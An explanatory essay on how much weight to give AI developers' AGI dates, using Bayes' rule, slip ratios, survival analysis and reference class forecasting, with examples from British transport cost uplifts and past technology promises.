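Developers' dates for AGI are mostly years or decades earlier than independent ones, and someone planning a career, a law or an investment has to decide how much weight to give each. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, how much a date should change a forecast depends on how likely the speaker was to give that date anyway. The probabilities in the examples below are illustrative, not estimates of when AGI will arrive.

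### Updating on one developer's date

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 20 percent chance, without having taken any account of what developers say. A developer then announces that AGI will arrive by 2030. The forecaster thinks the developer would say this with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.7 if it were false, because investors like a near date either way. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a statement is if the claim is true than if it is false, in this case 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that ratio:

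odds before = 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

odds after = 0.25 × (0.9 / 0.7) ≈ 0.32

probability after = 0.32 / 1.32 ≈ 24%

The table compares this with two other statements.

| Statement | Probability if AGI arrives by 2030 | Probability if it does not | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: "by 2030" | 0.9 | 0.7 | 24% |
| Disinterested expert: "by 2030" | 0.7 | 0.15 | 54% |
| Developer: "not before 2035" | 0.05 | 0.3 | 4% |

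The expert is less likely than the developer to say "AGI by 2030", even when it is true. But the expert seldom says it when it is false, so the forecaster should raise the estimate much more after hearing it from the expert. If the developer gives a later date, the forecaster should cut the estimate to 4 percent, because a developer who expected AGI by 2030 would have almost no reason to make a statement against its own interest.

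Discounting a developer's early date means changing an estimate only slightly after hearing it. It is usually a mistake to treat the early date as a reason to expect a later one, though people sometimes do. Suppose a forecaster already gives a technology a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2030. If the developer is equally likely to say "by 2030" whether or not it is true, the estimate should stay at 20 percent. It should fall only if the developer is more likely to say "by 2030" when it is false. That could happen if struggling laboratories promised more than successful ones, but a forecaster would need evidence of it.

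The forecaster in the example should expect to hear "by 2030" about 74 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7), and so learns little from hearing it. The forecaster learns more from a date that is late by the speaker's own standards. If a laboratory that always takes five years off its real schedule promises seven years when the forecaster expected five, the forecaster should add two years to the estimate.

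The method's weak point is the 0.7, which is a guess. If the developer would say "by 2030" 50 percent of the time when it is false, the estimate should rise to 31 percent, but if the developer would say it 85 percent of the time, the estimate should rise only to 21 percent. A good record of past claims would narrow this range, but it would have to include milestones that developers could have forecast but did not. The few AI claims from 2024 and 2025 that have been graded leave those out.

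### Five firms with the same incentive

If five developers all say "by 2030", their statements are not independent, because the firms are competing for the same investors. A forecaster who multiplies the odds by 1.29 five times, reaching 47 percent, is wrongly treating them as independent.

Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that investors reward early dates so strongly that every developer gives one regardless of the evidence. Otherwise, each developer judges the evidence separately and says "by 2030" with probability 0.75 if it is true and 0.25 if it is false. For a single developer, this gives the same figures as before:

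0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9 and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7

For five developers who all agree, the figures are

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.695 and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.600

The likelihood ratio is now only 1.16, so the forecaster's estimate rises only to 22 percent, which is lower than after hearing one developer. Five firms that judged the evidence separately would probably not all agree, so unanimous agreement suggests that the firms are giving investors what they want.

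If four of the five say "by 2030" and one says it will take longer, the forecaster learns that investors are not dictating the answer. The four early dates then count as the developers' own judgments, and the estimate rises to 87 percent. That figure is far too high in practice, because real developers read the same papers, hire each other's staff and can make the same mistakes. But some disagreement among developers should make the majority more believable, and five identical statements should count for little more than one.

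### Calculating a slip ratio

Bayes' rule as used above answers a yes-or-no question about one date. To find out how late promises of a given kind usually run, a forecaster can collect slip ratios. Before looking at the result, the forecaster should decide which promise to use, the latest date it allowed and what counts as keeping it.

Those choices can change the answer. Apollo took just under 8.2 of the 8.6 years that Kennedy had allowed, so its slip ratio is 0.95. The ratio is about 1.3 if measured against late 1967, the latest landing date that Webb offered Kennedy in 1962.

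In 1965, DeBakey offered a permanent artificial heart within three to five years. Nobody has produced one yet, so the ratio of actual to promised time has no final value. After 61 years, it is at least 12 measured against five years and at least 20 measured against three. The five-year minimum rises by 0.2 every year. The final ratio could be 13 or 50, or the heart may never be built.

An average delay that leaves out unmet goals is too low, and so is one that counts them as met today. Medical statisticians use survival analysis to handle the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

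Suppose ten advocates each made a promise. Five have kept theirs, with slip ratios of 0.9, 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 3. The other five promises are still open, with ratios so far of 1.1, 1.6, 2.5, 4 and 12. For each ratio at which a promise was kept, the forecaster calculates the share of promises under observation at that ratio that remained open, then multiplies the shares together.

| Slip ratio when a promise was kept | Promises under observation | Share left open | Running product |
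|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 1.2 | 8 | 7/8 | 79% |
| 1.5 | 7 | 6/7 | 68% |
| 2 | 5 | 4/5 | 54% |
| 3 | 3 | 2/3 | 36% |

The number under observation drops from 10 to 8 between the first two rows because one advocate kept a promise at a ratio of 0.9 and another promise has only reached 1.1, so its status at 1.2 is unknown. The running product falls below half at a ratio of 3, which is the estimated median. Ignoring the open promises would have given a median of 1.5, and counting them all as kept today would have given 1.8. The calculation assumes that promises that drop out early have the same prospects as the rest. It also leaves 36 percent of promises open at the end, and the data cannot show whether anyone will ever keep them.

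This matters for AI because most of the promises are recent. If a hundred developers had promised something in 2025 for 2030, only those who finished early would have a final slip ratio by 2026. An average of completed promises would therefore make developers look more punctual than they are.

### Famous failures and complete records

Relying on a list of famous failures leads to the opposite error, overestimating how late a typical promise runs. Suppose that out of 100 promises, advocates keep 60 on time, take twice as long as promised on 30, and five times as long on 10. The average slip ratio, actual time divided by promised time, is 1.7. A historian who remembers all ten of the worst cases, ten of the middling ones and three of the successes would get an average of 3.2. DeBakey's artificial heart and the cure for cancer by 1976 are well known partly because they missed their dates by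 so much, so they are a poor guide to typical delays.

Complete records give much smaller ratios. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020) compares planned and actual schedules, counted from each project's approval. The consultancy Oxford Global Projects wrote it for the UK Department for Transport. The table converts the report's figures into slip ratios.

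| Type of project | Number | Median | Mean | One in five exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 133 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 1.61 |
| Roads | 340 | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.57 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 1.04 | 1.17 | 1.40 |
| Buildings | 112 | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.68 |
| IT, worldwide | 1,318 | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.58 |
| IT, United Kingdom only | 36 | 1.51 | 1.78 | 2.40 |

These ratios are probably too low for a new technology, since nobody knows as much about AGI as road builders know about roads. They also leave out projects that were never finished, and the means exclude the most extreme 5 percent at each end. But they show how far a full set of cases can differ from a memorable few. A typical railway takes only about a fifth longer than planned to open, even though its promoters have a strong incentive to make it look quick to build.

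### Reference class forecasting

*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Daniel Kahneman's story about the use of such records. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. He said that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and he thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, at least 3.2 times as long as any member had expected.

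The expert knew all this when he wrote down his own estimate, but he had thought only about the project in front of him. Reference class forecasting starts instead with the record of similar projects. The forecaster first chooses a class of past projects that is large enough for statistics but similar enough to be relevant, then finds the distribution of their results, and finally decides where the new project belongs in it.

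The curriculum teams also show why a forecast should state the chance of failure separately. Only 60 percent of them ever finished, so half of all the teams had finished only when five-sixths of the successful ones had, probably near the top of the seven-to-ten-year range. Someone who averaged only the successful teams' times would have chosen an earlier date and missed the 40 percent chance that the curriculum would never be finished.

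### The British uplifts

In 2003 the British Treasury concluded that people appraising public projects were systematically too optimistic, and told them to correct their estimates with data from past projects. The following year, the Department for Transport published percentages, called optimism bias uplifts, for planners to add to their cost estimates. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI had calculated them from completed projects. A project with an uplift at the 50 percent level has an even chance of going over budget, and at the 80 percent level the chance falls to one in five.

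Consultants first used the uplifts in October 2004, to check the plan for a second tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25 percent for risk and optimism, making about £320 million. For a 50 percent chance of staying within budget, the rail uplift was 40 percent, which raised the estimate to £357 million. For an 80 percent chance, it was 57 percent, which raised it to £400 million. The consultants warned that even these figures might be too low, because the uplifts were meant for projects at final approval and this one was much less advanced.

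The uplifts themselves have changed as the data have grown.

| | 2004: projects | 50% level | 80% level | 2020: projects | 50% level | 80% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% | 977 | 16% | 47% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% | 355 | 19% | 60% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% | 117 | 20% | 62% |

The consultancy considers 20 to 30 similar projects enough for a useful reference class. Yet the typical overrun for rail fell by half when the class grew from 46 projects to 355. Anyone who forecasts AGI from a dozen past technologies should expect their estimate to be at least as unstable.

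A forecaster should also be cautious about the 2020 figures for early estimates. Between the first business case and the last, the 80 percent uplift falls by exactly 61 percentage points for six of the seven types of project, from rail to computer systems. Separate measurements would be unlikely to agree so closely, so the consultancy probably applied one adjustment to all six. The table in the government's report therefore provides less evidence than it appears to about early promises, which are the ones that most resemble a forecast of AGI.

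### Whether the uplifts improved accuracy

Park (2021) reports the most favorable result in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, a study of 107 major projects. After the British government required reference class forecasting, the average overrun on British projects fell from 38 percent to 5 percent. British projects also beat their target rate of finishing within budget by 12 percent, while American projects, whose planners did not use the method, fell short of theirs by 17 percent.

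The 38 percent comes from a 2002 review of different projects, because the government had not kept the older records. Overruns could also fall that much without anyone's judgment improving. A project budgeted at £100 million that costs £138 million runs over by 38 percent. If planners add an uplift of 32 percent, the budget becomes £132 million and the same project runs over by about 5 percent. This still helps a treasury that needs to know its total bill.

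A forecaster who corrects for optimism can also overcorrect and be just as wrong in the other direction. Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic (2010), in *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches*, studied an Australian road authority that set its safety margins partly from past results. Its 36 projects came in 9.7 percent under budget on average, while 38 projects with conventional margins ran over by 3.9 percent, so the conventional estimates were closer. In 11 water projects where planners had estimated the risk of each part separately, costs were 3.5 percent under budget and varied much less. These groups were small and did different kinds of work.

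In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 articles and found that most direct comparisons favored the method. An exception was Iceland, where transport planners' estimates were already fairly accurate. *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation*, by contrast, concludes that the method does not produce more accurate estimates. Critics discussed in the review by Cantarelli and colleagues argue that overruns come more from complexity and uncertainty than from bias. They may be right, but a record of past overruns is useful to a forecaster whatever caused them.

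Nearly all this evidence concerns costs. The Treasury wanted planners to adjust their schedules too, but Park notes that the Department for Transport applied the method only to costs. For dates, the 2020 report cites a study of ten British offshore wind farms that recommended extending schedules by 30 percent to get a 60 percent chance of finishing on time. It also cites a study of 399 political forecasters, in which those trained in probability made more accurate forecasts. Learning to use comparison classes and base rates helped them most. Forecasting politics is more like forecasting AGI than planning a road is, though political questions usually have answers within a year or so.

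Kahneman and Flyvbjerg have disagreed about whether the method works on people who deliberately distort their estimates. Flyvbjerg expected such people to resist it because they don't want an accurate figure. Kahneman told Park that it should work on them too, provided an independent body does the check. An outside forecaster can do the check without a developer's cooperation, but developers could respond by promising even earlier dates.

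### Which class AGI belongs to

Flyvbjerg admits that choosing a class is harder for new technologies than for a city's first tram line. For AGI, the choice can change the forecast by decades. Suppose a developer says in late 2026 that AGI will arrive by late 2030, four years away. Applying the median slip ratio for railways moves the date to 2031, and applying the median for British computer projects moves it to late 2032. The invented set of ten promises, with a median ratio of 3, gives 2038. DeBakey's minimum ratio of 12 gives 2074 at the earliest.

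None of these classes is right, because a railway is too familiar a technology and the heart is a single case that people remember because it failed. The best available class would be every dated promise about a new technology made to a funder in a certain period, including the forgotten ones and those that came true. Until someone compiles it, a forecaster should try several classes and keep a wide range of dates, since picking one class because its answer looks sensible only restates the forecaster's prior opinion.

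Once a reference class is reasonably large, the similarity of its projects seems to matter more than their number. The UK government report describes a test on construction projects in which the class drawn from a single company gave the most accurate cost forecasts. A forecaster therefore has reason to check how a developer's earlier dates turned out before turning to data on railways.

### Reading a developer's statement

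A forecaster should judge a developer's evidence separately from the date that comes with it. Suppose a developer lets outside auditors confirm that its system can do research tasks that take people a month. If the forecaster thinks this result is three times as likely if AGI arrives by 2030 as if it doesn't, a 20 percent estimate for AGI by 2030 should rise to 43 percent, whoever built the system. The developer's claim that AGI will therefore arrive by 2030 adds almost no evidence, because the developer would have made it anyway. The forecaster should still ask which tests the developer ran and did not publish, since a company chooses which results to show.

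A forecaster should also judge a company filing or a costly act by how likely it would be if the claim were false. Warnings in a prospectus should barely change the forecast, because lawyers would include them either way. Large orders for computers are better evidence. If a developer would place them with probability 0.8 when AGI is coming by 2030 and 0.5 when it isn't, seeing the orders should raise a forecaster's estimate of AGI by 2030 from 20 to 29 percent.

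If an early date attracts money that speeds up the work, as it may in AI, the forecaster should move the estimated date earlier when the money arrives. The forecaster should not treat the funding as a sign that the developer had better information.

A speaker's own record is useful, but few people have made enough dated promises for it to stand alone. One remedy is to average it with the record of the wider class. Suppose a chief executive has made three promises with an average slip ratio of 1.2, while the class averages 2. If the forecaster gives the class as much weight as six personal promises, the expected ratio is

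(3 × 1.2 + 6 × 2) / 9 ≈ 1.7

Nine personal promises with the same average would lower it to about 1.5. The record should also cover similar goals, because someone who can predict next year's share of AI-written code may have no special talent for predicting AGI. If a hundred people guess at random, a few will seem accurate by chance, and interviewers will invite those few back.

Forecasters should discount the dates of skeptics with a financial interest just as they discount those of developers. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 20 percent, and a researcher raising money for a rival approach says "not before 2035". Suppose also that the researcher would say this with probability 0.9 if AGI will not arrive by 2030 and 0.7 if it will. The estimate should then fall only to 16 percent. If the researcher instead says "by 2030", which they would say with probability 0.3 if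 AGI will arrive by then and 0.05 if it will not, the estimate should rise to 60 percent. A forecaster who discounts developers heavily but accepts every interested skeptic at face value will predict dates that are too late.

### Discounting only once

A forecaster can easily make the same correction twice. In the "by 2030" example, the 0.7 already allows for the developer's need for money, so lowering the resulting 24 percent because the developer is biased would count that bias twice. A forecaster can multiply a developer's promised wait by a slip ratio or update on the statement with Bayes' rule, but should not do both with the same statement. Slip ratios from funded projects already include the selection effect, because it is part of the reason those projects ran late.

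A UK government note on rail costs explains that optimism bias is measured without the allowance for risk that planners had already made, so a bias of 20 percent does not mean that they underestimated costs by 20 percent. With both the allowances and the uplifts for optimism bias included, costs rose by only about 7 percent on average. The Department for Transport study of rail projects recommends replacing the uplift with a risk assessment in the later stages of planning, because a good assessment makes the uplift unnecessary.

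A forecaster could make the same error with a laboratory's schedule. Suppose its engineers expect to need five years and the laboratory announces six, to be safe. If similar schedules without a margin have an average slip ratio of 1.28, the corrected figure is 5 × 1.28 = 6.4 years. The error would be to multiply the announced six years by 1.28, which gives 7.7 years.

A forecaster can also count developers' statements twice if the starting estimate already reflects them. The 20 percent in the example did not account for those statements, but the median on Metaculus comes from people who read the news and have already reacted to what Altman, Amodei and Musk have said. Starting from that median and then updating on the same statements would give developers too much influence.

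### Whether insiders know more

Developers can object that this method discards the best information available. Their staff see unreleased models and internal tests, and people without that access have often been too pessimistic about AI. They can ask why a poorly informed outsider should be able to move the estimate to 54 percent when a developer can move it only to 24 percent.

Suppose an insider knows for certain whether AGI will arrive by 2030. They say "by 2030" whenever it is true, and also 70 percent of the time when it is false, because the company needs money. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so a forecaster who starts at 20 percent should move to only 26 percent. That is just two percentage points higher than the estimate based on the ordinary developer's claim, because the forecaster can't tell whether the insider is sharing knowledge or trying to raise money. Crawford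 and Sobel found a similar limit on cheap talk.

Disagreement about how much to discount a developer's date is mainly about candor. If insiders would say "by 2030" only 30 percent of the time when that date is wrong, hearing them say it should raise the estimated probability that it is right to 45 percent. Someone who trusts developers more than this should be able to point to milestones that developers said were far away even though they could have profited from promising them sooner.

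Outsiders' past pessimism is a good reason to be less confident in late dates, and a forecaster may want to start above 20 percent because of it. But it doesn't make a developer's early date more informative, because the developer would probably have given the same date even in a decade of slow progress.

Insiders could address this by meeting Flyvbjerg's condition for project managers, who may use a lower uplift only if they have evidence that they estimate significantly better than the people who ran the earlier projects. The consultants in Edinburgh looked for such evidence and found the case for a lower uplift weak. An AI developer could supply this kind of evidence by predicting its next model's results on specified tests before training begins, giving the predictions to an outside body, and letting that body publish the scores even if they are unflattering.
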